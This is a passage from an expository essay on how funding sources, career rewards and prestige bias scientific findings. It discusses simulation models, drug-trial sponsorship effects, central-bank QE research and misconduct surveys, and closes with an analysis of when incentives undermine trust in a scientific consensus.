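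Holman and Bruner's model assumes that a company's money never affects a researcher's judgement. The community still settled on the better option less often when the company funded research, and less often again when it paid more. The effect disappeared if all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no reason to favour some over others. Public funding made matters worse if the agency rewarded productivity, because the company's money had already made its favoured researchers productive. Public funding helped only if the agency ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

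A real company does not know in advance how each scientist's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) raised this objection in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* and modelled a company that has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce welcome results. The company still pulled the community away from the truth, more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. A second funder who chose scientists at random counteracted much of the effect. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think lotteries among sound proposals deserve a trial, though they want more modelling first. Their simulated company could fund as many scientists as it liked, which few real companies can.

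A partisan funder can therefore exploit variety of method, which philosophers usually recommend as a protection against bias. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for approving medicines limit this influence by limiting the variety of methods. A funder can also mislead without backing any faulty method. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which pays for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Such research can be true and important and still draw attention away from soft drinks.

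### The price of disagreeing

Winkle, an early enthusiast for the quick method, later found signs that the heart drugs could have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. The companies cancelled their contracts with him. His better-funded colleagues would publish more than he could, so the companies did not have to argue with him or silence him.

Dissent can also take more work even when nobody gains from suppressing it. Suppose an editor accepts a paper only if its claim is more likely true than not. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, one in ten is true, and a positive result raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, so the editor accepts. Now a dissenter submits an equally good experiment whose result contradicts the consensus. The editor thought there was a 1% chance that the dissenter was right, and the experiment raises this to about 14%, so the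 editor reasonably declines. The dissenter needs a second independent success, which would raise the chance to 72%, and so has to do twice the work for one paper.

That policy is sensible if the editor's 1% rests on good evidence, but if the evidence is slanted, the policy protects the slant. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Romeijn and Heesen prove more generally, with minimal assumptions about how journals work, that impartial editing puts less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage, which then makes them less attractive to join. A young scientist who has doubts may work on something else, and her colleagues will never learn about those doubts.

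O'Connor mentions Garrett Lisi, a physicist and surfer who in 2007 proposed an ambitious theory to unify physics, which much of the profession soon rejected. Anyone who proposes something so novel risks being seen as an outsider or a quack. But as with the scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS, rejection does not show that the field is wrong.

### Why the slant has to be shared

Suppose a second team repeats the tests behind the 125 positive results from the original example, with the same power and 5% false-positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first team's, it will confirm 64 of the 80 true results and only about 2 of the 45 false ones. The share of false results falls from 36% among the original positives to about 3% among those that pass both tests.

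Repeating the study helps much less if both teams share a fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument or a misleading measure. The table assumes that a false result from a shared fault will always recur.

| Who repeats the 125 positive results | True results left | False results left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| A team with independent errors | 64 | about 2 | 3% |
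| A team whose faults explain half of the false results | 64 | about 24 | 27% |
| A team whose faults explain all of the false results | 64 | 45 | 41% |

In the last row, repeating the studies makes things worse, because every false result passes while some true ones fail by chance. Readers then have two studies supporting each false result.

Sloppiness alone is easier to correct. When loose methods have produced 180 false results, repeating the studies independently with equally loose methods leaves 36 false results and 64 true ones, so the share of false results falls from 69% to 36%. A second repeat lowers it to 12% and a third to 3%. But researchers have to carry out and publish those repeats, and Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever repeated. An isolated false finding may therefore survive for a long time. Specialists build on a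 consensus, though, and if they approach it in different ways, independent errors should start to show.

So a slant can corrupt a consensus only if nearly everyone whose work supports the consensus shares it. The heart drugs are a clear case. They did suppress arrhythmias, and any number of researchers could have confirmed that. The error was to take this as a sign that patients would live longer, and a trial exposed the error by measuring survival instead.

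Publication bias can also affect a whole field, since all the teams submit to the same journals, but it can't easily make a false claim look well tested. If 20 teams test a true hypothesis with 80% power, about 16 will get a positive result. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 320 teams would have to test a false hypothesis to get 16 positive results, and the other 304 results would have to go unreported. That is plausible for a cheap psychology experiment but much less so for research that needs a satellite. Loose methods make publication bias more dangerous because they raise the false-positive rate. At 20%, 80 teams would be enough.

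### The case for credit-seeking

An older tradition in philosophy holds that the desire for credit is good for science. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, trace what they call the invisible hand argument through David Hull, Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens. According to this argument, scientists seek recognition for selfish reasons, but the rules for awarding it make knowledge grow. Kitcher wrote in 1993 of making "good epistemic use of the grubbiest motives".

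Part of the argument is that competition for credit spreads scientists across methods. Suppose 12 scientists can attack a problem by two methods, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 12% chance, and that those who chose the successful method split the credit. If each scientist simply picked the likelier method, all 12 would work on it. Each would then expect 5% of the credit, while someone who switched to the other method would have a 12% chance of getting all of it. Scientists seeking credit would keep switching until ten were on the first method and two on the second, when each would expect 6%. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, this group has about a 65% chance that at least one method works, compared with 60% if everyone used the likelier method.

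Scientists can also earn credit for finding mistakes. Hull pointed out that scientists need to use each other's findings, so they care whether those findings are reliable. A team that builds on one of the 45 false results will waste months and has good reason to find out why its work keeps failing. Zollman (2019), in *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme*, like Bright, doubts that scientists would cheat less if they cared more about truth, and adds that caring more might have other bad consequences.

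However, effort spreads only if scientists can afford to switch methods. The two mavericks in the example will make no progress if every grant panel backs the method with a 60% chance. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, point out that people who choose their experiments independently may still herd towards the most promising approach. More variety isn't always better, either. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the things that keep scientists' approaches varied can also stop them from agreeing promptly on a successful theory.

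When it comes to catching errors, Uygun Tunc and Pritchard think the invisible hand's defenders looked only at science's successes. They point to findings that a study's citations don't show whether it held up when repeated, or even whether it was retracted, so citing a paper evidently doesn't mean relying on it. They expect scientists who want credit but also care about truth to behave much like pure truth-seekers in a field with reliable methods, mature theory and plenty of money. They expect the two groups to behave differently where standards are weak and jobs are scarce, because the methods that get papers published there are no longer the ones that get things right.

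Seeking credit is likely to help science when other people have to use a result, errors in it become obvious, and exposing them brings recognition. For example, an engineer who relies on a false measurement of a metal's strength will soon find out that it is wrong. Seeking credit is likely to do harm when committees count papers, few people use the findings, and theory gives little guidance about which ideas are likely to be true. Both situations may occur in one discipline, so a single verdict on science, or even on psychology, is probably too coarse.

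Timing also matters, because a scientist may get credit for a result long before anyone finds out that it is wrong. *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* (Heesen, 2024) examines the effect of this delay over roughly the five years before a decision on a permanent post. Its model covers everything from sloppiness to invented data, and treats them alike because they all increase productivity at the expense of reliability. In the main example, an honest paper earns one unit of credit a year and a dubious one earns 1.25. Colleagues expose dubious papers at a rate of one in four per year, compared with one in six for honest papers, and the author of an exposed dubious paper loses credit.

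A single paper published at the start of the five years brings the honest author about 3.4 units of credit and the dishonest one about 2.5. But early credit also brings grants, students and time, which lead to more papers. When Heesen included this effect, the gap nearly disappeared, with 21.5 units for the honest author and 21.3 for the dishonest one. A scientist who needs a job may also care less about her average credit than about reaching a threshold. With the threshold at 30 units, dubious methods gave her a 26.6% chance of success and honest ones 24.2%. Dubious methods make the credit she earns more variable, which helps if she would probably fall short otherwise.

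Heesen repeated the exercise with thousands of other combinations of values. When unexposed dubious papers earned 10% extra credit, dishonesty had the higher expected payoff in 17% of the combinations, and when they earned 60% extra, it did in over 99%. The highest scores in the simulations went to lucky dishonest scientists. This can happen without any scientist calculating the payoffs, because departments that promote whoever meets their standards will end up with more people whose habits help them meet those standards. Heesen admits that his numbers are fairly arbitrary and that the prediction about famous scientists is hard to test, because nobody can sample undiscovered frauds. He advises against suspecting anyone without specific evidence.

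Zollman finds the same pattern in a simpler model and compares it to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of ill-gotten credit makes the next possible. He doubts that harsher punishment would solve the problem, partly because a scientist might hide a failed replication to avoid ruining a friend. His example is Brian Wansink, a Cornell researcher who studied how things like bowl size affect how much people eat. By April 2019 Wansink's work had more than 28,000 citations, although Cornell had found in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. Outsiders started checking his numbers because of a blog post in which he praised a student for searching a failed study until something in it looked significant, and they found that his results were unreliable.

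## Measured effects of funders and careers on findings

Simulations of scientific careers use assumed numbers, but measuring how rewards affect real findings requires comparing researchers who study the same question and stand to gain from different answers. Few fields allow this comparison. Drug trials come closest because rival companies often pay for tests of the same medicines. Economics allows a rougher comparison because central banks employ many of the people who evaluate their policies.

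### The same drugs with different sponsors

Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer tend to favour its drug. This does not show that the money distorts results, since a company might fund trials only of drugs it has good reason to think will work, or might test them against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both, and accounted for this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders.

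Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993. Over the next decade and a half, the company funded 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestselling antidepressant, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. But three trials are very few. If funding made no difference and 13 of the 17 trials were going to favour Effexor anyway, there would still be about a 12% chance that it did better in at most one of those three.

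Oostrom therefore collected as many such pairs as possible, starting from two large reviews that had gathered almost every available trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. All the trials were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug. The main analysis covers the 509 published trials, with 1,215 groups of patients. A drug counted as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had paid for the trial, employed an author or appeared in an author's declared conflicts of interest.

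For 42 combinations of drugs, the drug's own company was involved in some trials but not others. In 31 of the combinations, the drug had a bigger lead over its comparator when the company was involved. The difference was large for the antidepressant paroxetine. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients taking it responded, against 31% of those taking a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points.

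Oostrom expressed efficacy in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the results vary, to combine drugs with different rating scales. The average lead over the placebo, or over the weakest drug if a trial had no placebo, was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17, about half of that lead. The sponsorship effect was 83% of the average lead when only company-funded trials were compared, and 39% when company-funded trials were compared with trials that had no company sponsor. This difference would make sense if each firm's trials lean towards its own product, because the biases in two firms' trials would then be in opposite directions. For antipsychotics, a quarter of the data, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

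Companies tend to test their drugs earlier than others do, and early results may look good by luck and then fade. When Oostrom adjusted for each trial's timing relative to the drug's approval, the effect fell only to 0.14. Differences in dose, length, number of patients and patients' age, sex or severity of illness together accounted for only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error reached 45%, so trial design may matter more than this suggests.

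Such checks also miss some aspects of study design. In 1996 an independent review found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb was ineffective against major depression. Pfizer's researchers criticised the earlier studies for using too low a dose of the comparison drug, while Pfizer's critics complained that its trial tested the herb on patients too seriously depressed for anyone to recommend it to them. Both conclusions could be correct for the patients studied.

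Publication bias explains much more. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Strong results were much more likely to be published than weak ones when a patient group's treatment had a sponsor. Weak results were published nearly as often as strong ones when the treatment had no sponsor, so journals were evidently willing to publish disappointing trials, and most of the selection seems to have happened before submission.

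The share of the sponsorship effect that unpublished trials explain depends on how many there are. Adding each known unpublished trial once reduces the effect by 20%. But when Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that roughly four trials exist for every one with visible results. If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the reduction is about 50%. If every trial in the sample does, it is about 90%. These calculations assume that the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, so the evidence supports only a rough range, from a fifth of the effect to nearly all of it.

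From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect then declined by a statistically significant amount. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though this difference was only marginally significant. Registration may explain only part of the decline, because only 12% of the sample had a registration number and a 2007 US law began requiring companies to report results.

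None of this shows that the doctors who ran the sponsored trials were dishonest, since they could have reported every one accurately. A manager who withheld three trials with poor results and sent the fourth to a journal, knowing what prescribers would conclude, would be concealing evidence, like the wheat researcher who left out the wet end of the field. Oostrom could observe that trials were missing but not why they were withheld.

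### Central banks that judge their own policies

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large amounts of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Central banks also employ economists who estimate how well the policy worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared those economists' estimates with estimates by economists elsewhere, nearly all at universities, using 54 papers on the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

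| | Papers with a central bank author | Papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak rise in output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Average peak rise in prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

The central bank papers also used more favourable adjectives in their abstracts. The gap remained when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers, gave more weight to highly cited ones or controlled for the type of economic model. They did not find that economists rated their own bank's purchases more highly than other banks', as simple loyalty would lead them to do, but the test was weak because few papers covered more than one country.

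To see whether careers played a part, Fabo and colleagues traced the job titles of central bank authors after each paper came out. Of the 33 cases, involving 27 people, the author's next job change was a promotion in 19, a demotion in 4 and a move at the same rank in 10. An estimated effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with an improvement of 0.59 of a rank, where one rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The sample is tiny and includes only people who stayed in central banking and changed jobs within five years. When they added authors with no recorded change, the link was no longer significant, which they attributed to out-of-date CVs. Estimated effects on prices were not significantly linked to promotion.

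The German Bundesbank is a contrary case because its leaders disliked the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Two former Bundesbank officials reportedly resigned from posts at the European Central Bank in protest. If economists lean towards their employer's view, Bundesbank papers should be unusually negative about QE. Their estimates of the peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points lower than those of academics, while estimates from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points higher. Bundesbank papers also found larger effects on prices than academics did, which fits, since many Germans feared that QE would cause too much inflation. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and the difference was not significant under the stricter statistical test, so the evidence on output is weak.

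Central bank managers have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo and colleagues, 9 said that management reviewed every draft paper before release, and 16 said that the head of research had to approve every one. Review can also catch mistakes, so these answers do not show that managers slanted any research.

Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek disputed the gap itself. Both had a stake in the question, having written papers in the sample while working at the Bank of England. Fabo and Jančoková, who worked at central banks, had a stake too. In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) pointed out that ordinary regression squares each paper's distance from the average, so a few extreme estimates can dominate the result, and here those came from papers with mostly central bank authors. For bond purchases worth 1% of national income,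 the ordinary method gives a gap in the peak effect on output of 0.16 percentage points between central bank and academic papers. The gap fell to 0.06 with a method based on the median and to 0.02 with one that gives outliers very little weight, and neither figure was statistically significant. The gap in estimated effects on prices also shrank, from about 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.10, but the findings on tone and promotion held up.

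Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty shades of QE*, replied that the extreme papers were competent and among the most influential in the field. As chair of the US Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke relied on one of them in a speech to argue that bond purchases had significantly helped the economy. Fabo and colleagues also recalculated the gap at different points in the range of estimates. It was positive at every point, though mostly not statistically significant, and ran from 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the range to 1.87 near the top.

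Both sides have a point, because they are answering somewhat different questions. A paper's influence is no evidence that its estimate is right, and Weale and Wieladek's methods seem better for testing whether a typical central bank economist finds larger effects than a typical academic. Their results suggest that any difference is modest. But if a handful of very optimistic papers shaped what policymakers believed, it matters that central banks produced nearly all of them.

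Fabo and colleagues say they have not shown that central bank research is biased. Academics might be the ones who are wrong. The difference in findings could also arise without incentives. Economists who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks while sceptics stay at universities, and each group may then interpret the evidence according to its existing beliefs. Nobody has tested this for QE, and the Bundesbank case does not settle the question, because economists who doubted QE may have been happier working there.

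Elsewhere in economics, researchers' opinions do seem to track their results. Fabo and colleagues cite Asatryan and colleagues (2020) and Jelveh and colleagues (2018), who link economists' national background and political orientation to their estimates of policy-relevant quantities such as the fiscal multiplier, which is how much output rises when a government spends more. But opinions can bias findings even when researchers gain nothing from the bias. If an economist would report the same multiplier whoever employed her and whatever her pay or prospects, incentives would not explain her findings, even if they were badly biased. Hiring people with different opinions might then help, but reforming the promotion system would not.

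### When a leading scientist dies

A famous scientist can also affect a field through prestige alone. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Earlier researchers found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) asked the slightly different question of whether a star scientist's death changes who works in the field.

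"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. It used software that compares papers' titles, abstracts and subject keywords to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. It then compared what happened in these subfields after the deaths with what happened in 31,142 matched subfields around similar scientists who were still alive. The timing of a death rarely depends on the state of the scientist's subfield, so the comparison is about as close to an experiment as this kind of question permits. The two sets of subfields had been growing at similar rates before the deaths.

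After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years these outsiders had made up for the whole decline. Most of them had done little or nothing in the subfield before. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

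Azoulay and colleagues found almost no sign that the stars had been keeping outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had served on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, especially from the most eminent stars. After the death of a star with above-median citations, outsiders' output rose by about 13%, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% for stars below the median. The priority rule would make perfectly honest scientists reluctant in the same way.

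The star's collaborators, however, may keep outsiders out. In subfields where more of them sat on NIH panels, outsiders published no more than before, while elsewhere outsiders' output rose by about 14%. Fields whose members mostly wrote papers with one another also attracted fewer newcomers. These comparisons are weaker than the main one because they are correlations, the figure for panels rests on less than a tenth of the subfields examined, and the differences were not always significant. Collaborators on a grant panel may also sincerely prefer the kind of work they know.

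The newcomers did not overturn the star's ideas. Azoulay and colleagues measured whether later papers that cited the new work stopped citing what came before it, as they would if it had replaced the old view, and found no radical disruption. Prestige had delayed new ideas but, as far as anyone can tell, had not sustained a false consensus. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, with its huge teams, or pure mathematics, with its very small ones.

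### What scientists admit to

Dishonesty is harder to measure than output because the people who know about it have good reason to keep quiet. In 2020 Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues in the Netherlands emailed researchers in every discipline a survey that added chance to the answers on misconduct, so that no single "yes" proved anything about the person who gave it. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022), they estimate from 6,813 replies that 4.3% of respondents had invented data or results in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified some. About 8.3% had done at least one, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

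These figures are higher than those from most surveys. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three reviews of earlier surveys in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14% to 30% said they had seen colleagues do it. Because a whole department may know about the same culprit, the second range is not an estimate of how many scientists cheat. The Dutch method probably drew more honest answers, but at the universities where the team could calculate a response rate, only about 21% of those invited replied, and cheats may have been more or less willing than others to take part.

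Questionable practices were far more common, with 51.3% of the Dutch respondents saying they frequently engaged in at least one of the 11 listed. "Frequently" meant 5 or above on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The most common was failing to submit sound negative studies for publication, which 17.5% reported doing frequently, including 25.3% of those in the natural and engineering sciences. In addition, 17% frequently gave too little space to their studies' flaws, and 14% frequently cited selectively to support their convictions. The list also included poor note-taking and neglecting junior colleagues, which are bad habits but hardly deceptive, so the 51.3% figure is a poor measure of how many findings are slanted.

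Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, distinguish between whether researchers have ever used a questionable practice and how often they use it, which such surveys tend to confuse. They asked 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria about their recent publications. Nine in ten admitted to at least one questionable practice, and the typical respondent admitted to three of the nine on the list. But the rates were about a third as high after accounting for frequency. Most researchers, it seems, use these practices occasionally, and few use them routinely. The response rate was 22% in Denmark and only 4% in the other countries, although the two groups gave very similar answers.

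Pressure to publish plays some part in this. In the Dutch survey, researchers who felt one standard deviation more pressure had 22% higher odds of frequently engaging in a questionable practice, which is equivalent to a rise from the average of 51% to about 56%. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found no significant link between pressure and fabrication or falsification. Their best estimate was 9% higher odds, but the data are compatible with anything from 25% lower to 59% higher. Believing that reviewers would spot misconduct had a stronger link, with odds of fabrication or falsification more than a third lower. Schneider and colleagues likewise found that perceived pressure was the strongest predictor of questionable practices among the features of the research system, and that conscientious people and those with longer careers reported fewer such practices.

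These surveys measure how much pressure people say they feel, and people who have cut corners may prefer to blame the system. *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (Fanelli, 2010) instead examined a large random sample of papers by US-based authors. Authors in states that produced more papers per head were more likely to report support for the hypothesis they had tested, and the difference grew after adjusting for each state's research spending. This fits the idea that competition leads to more positive results, but the evidence is indirect. Papers per head measure output rather than pressure, and scientists in productive states may have been better at choosing hypotheses.

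Pressure has a modest link to shortcuts but no proven link to outright fraud. The admitted fabrication is plainly dishonest, but the survey doesn't show whether people who left negative studies unpublished were concealing them.

### How far the findings move

The funding effects are large compared with the quantities researchers were trying to measure. Oostrom estimates that the gap between a sponsored drug and the others in its trial would shrink by about half without the sponsorship effect. A drug was 28 percentage points more likely to come out best in its trial when its own company was involved, against an average chance of 39%. Two similar antidepressants may differ so little that sponsorship can determine which one appears better. The sponsorship effect would usually not change the ranking of a drug that works well and one that does nothing.

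Oostrom also roughly estimated that if regulators and doctors discounted sponsored results to correct for bias, there would be about 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. Regulators may already allow for a trial's sponsor to some extent, which would make the change smaller.

The disagreement about QE is also about the size of the effect. On average, academic and central bank papers both found that bond purchases had a positive peak effect on output and prices. But a government deciding whether to rely on such purchases in the next recession would care whether the benefit was 1% of output or nearly 2%.

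Effects on timing are harder to measure than shifted estimates, but they may do more damage. In the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, outsiders contributed more after a prominent scientist died. Fabo and colleagues mention a World Bank study which found that foreign aid payments were followed by jumps in the recipient countries' deposits in tax havens, a pattern consistent with officials stealing some of the money. According to *The Economist*, the study passed internal review, but "higher officials" then blocked it, and it came out in 2020 after a substantial delay. In that case, managers held back an unwelcome result without any misconduct by the researchers.

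Bias in older research also persists after the conditions that produced it have changed. The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, but Prozac (approved in 1987) and Zoloft (1991) are still among the most widely used antidepressants. Much of the evidence on drugs of that age comes from trials that nobody had to register.

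## When an incentive counts against a conclusion

Oostrom could measure the sponsorship effect because different funders had paid for trials of the same drugs. People who accuse a whole field of letting money shape its conclusions rarely have a comparison like that. They point to a reward for reaching the field's conclusion and infer that outsiders should give the conclusion no weight. That inference is sometimes good, but it takes more steps than critics usually spell out.

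### From reward to unreliability

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward favours the position.
2. Scientists respond to the reward.
3. They would therefore have reached the position even if it were false.
4. Nothing has corrected them.
5. So their agreement is no evidence that the position is true.

A grant for studying a question is not a reward for one particular answer, though critics tend to treat the existence of such a reward as obvious. An American university collects the same overheads whatever its laboratories find, and the priority rule gives the biggest reward to whoever proves everybody else wrong. A critic first has to say who would reward which answer, and how they would find out what scientists had concluded.

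Scientists may also respond to a reward without changing their conclusions, for example by moving to a topic that has money. This objection is limited, because the money behind the heart drugs misled cardiologists without changing the methods of the researchers who received it. A critic doesn't have to show that anyone changed their mind, but does have to show some way the money influenced the agreement.

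The case against a conclusion based on incentives depends mostly on the claim that scientists would have agreed even if the conclusion were false. Whether they would have depends largely on how clearly the evidence settles the question. A reward strong enough to make a modestly effective drug look good may be far too weak to make a sugar pill look like a cure. No grant programme could get physicists to agree that ice sinks, because anyone can see it float in a glass of water.

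Miller discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that another expert's agreement adds weight to a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a thousand people blindly follow a guru, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Miller replies that experts can depend on each other without following blindly. Scientists in a large group divide up the work and criticise each other's results, and they often do better than isolated individuals would.

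The claim that nothing corrected the scientists needs its own evidence, since rival scientists and people who use a result have reasons to look for mistakes. Belief in the heart drugs lasted about a decade, until a trial that counted deaths ended it. A critic who thinks a field is wrong today should be able to say why the people who would gain from exposing the error have not done so. They may lack the money for a test, or the test may take twenty years.

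Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the agreement. A specialist who has examined the measurements herself can still rely on them if the same rewards didn't bias them too.

### Where a belief came from

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, so the daydream is no reason to reject it.

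The origin of a belief matters when it was the reason for trusting the belief. Suppose an outsider believes that benzene is a ring only because chemists agree that it is, and then learns that they all copied the idea from Kekulé without testing it. She should go back to what she would have thought without hearing the chemists' opinion.

A sound incentive argument removes support for a position without showing that the position is false. Critics often treat a discredited consensus as a reason to believe the opposite, but the opposite view needs its own evidence, and the people who promote it may have incentives too.

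A motive can count against the claim itself in one situation, when a determined search for evidence finds little. If a company has spent twenty years and a billion dollars trying to prove that its product works, and it can show only a few weak trials, that is a reason to doubt the product.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that specialists come to agree on 90% of the true claims of this kind and 10% of the false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, they will agree on 90 true ones and 10 false ones. So when the outsider hears that they agree on the claim, she should be 90% confident that it is true.

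Now suppose that rewards favour the claim, so that specialists also agree on 60% of the false ones. They will agree on 90 true claims and 60 false ones, so her confidence should fall to 60%. If rewards instead oppose the claim, agreement is harder to reach whether the claim is true or false. If specialists agree 50% of the time when the claim is true and 2% when it is false, she should be 96% confident, because 50 of the 52 claims they agree on are true.

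| Rewards | Agreement forms if true | Agreement forms if false | Confidence if specialists agree | Confidence if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Favour the claim | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Oppose the claim | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |

In the last column, where rewards oppose the claims, specialists fail to agree on half of the true ones. Their failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence against such claims, which is somewhat encouraging for people with unwelcome theories.

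How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on the ratio between the two chances of agreement. Agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9 in the neutral case, by 1.5 when rewards favour the claim and by 25 when they oppose it. An outsider who starts out 10% confident ends up at 50%, 14% or 74% respectively. Agreement is worthless as evidence only if the ratio is 1, meaning that specialists would agree on a false claim just as often as on a true one. A critic who dismisses a consensus entirely is therefore claiming that the evidence made no difference to what specialists decided. That is sometimes true, but the existence of a reward alone doesn't establish it.

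These percentages are invented, and a real critic would have to estimate the actual ones. The chance that specialists would agree on a false claim is especially hard to estimate, because it requires knowing what they would have said if the claim had been false.

### Conditions for trusting a consensus

Philosophers have therefore looked for visible signs that a consensus rests on knowledge. Tucker requires that there be many specialists, that nobody coerced them, and that no group among them shares a trait other than knowledge that would explain its agreement. Miller requires social diversity, shared standards, and varied lines of evidence.

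Tucker's example of coercion is the Soviet Union, where biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. Agreement among Soviet biologists was therefore plainly poor evidence for the theory. But coercion comes in degrees. A reviewer who turns down a grant application hasn't threatened anyone, but the rejection may feel much like a threat to an applicant whose laboratory will close. Pressure matters most when it silences people who have good evidence, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happens.

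Tucker compares a diverse group to a controlled experiment. If its members share nothing except the evidence, the evidence probably explains why they agree. Suppose two groups of specialists independently accept a claim that brings rewards to the first and trouble to the second. With the figures in the table, the first group's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 and the second's multiplies them by 25, which raises an outsider's confidence from 50% to about 97%.

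The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that different biases can push people in the same direction. Miller supports her with the history of peptic ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, specialists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Palmer, a prominent scientist, had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were better off selling antacids indefinitely than curing patients with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize.

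Tucker thinks that such coincidences are too unlikely to explain agreement in a large, diverse group. Miller answers that this is true only of complete agreement. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to adopt a view, the chance that all of them will is less than 1%, but the chance that more than 90 will is about 97%. The arithmetic is right, but Miller assumes that biases make each person 95% likely to agree, which is what Tucker doubts. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014.

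Miller also faces the objection that science produced good theories while excluding women and most of the world's peoples. He replies that some of those theories were less secure than they seemed. For example, researchers who thought of the egg as passive overlooked its active part in fertilisation.

A pattern that appears under two kinds of microscope is unlikely to come from a fault in one, and separate lines of evidence are valuable for the same reason. Miller asks only that the lines of evidence *seem* to agree, because experts have several ways of combining evidence and can get different answers from the same data. But a funder can manufacture the appearance of agreement, as in his example of the tobacco companies. Judging whether the evidence really agrees takes expertise, and an outsider who had that expertise would hardly need the consensus. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus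 and Dissent*, Miller raises a related problem for Naomi Oreskes, who trusts the climate consensus because the theory has marks of good science such as successful predictions. The theory would have the same marks if only a minority accepted it, so on her account the agreement itself adds nothing.

Specialists must also be agreeing about the same thing. Miller suspects that delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo were not, because their joint document used terms such as "reproductive rights" that everyone could interpret differently. The philosopher Steve Fuller thinks that even shared equations are not enough, because scientists may understand them in incompatible ways. Miller disagrees. Physicists all accept the mathematics of quantum mechanics but dispute what the theory means, and Miller would limit their consensus to the mathematics.

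### Six tests

The conditions are about the people who agree. An outsider can also examine the rewards directly by asking six questions that follow from the steps of the incentive argument.

1. Which way does the reward point? If a position costs its holders money or standing, rewards can't explain it, and agreement is worth more than usual. Often different rewards point in different directions.
2. Do findings differ between funders? Matching findings are reassuring only if the funders want different things.
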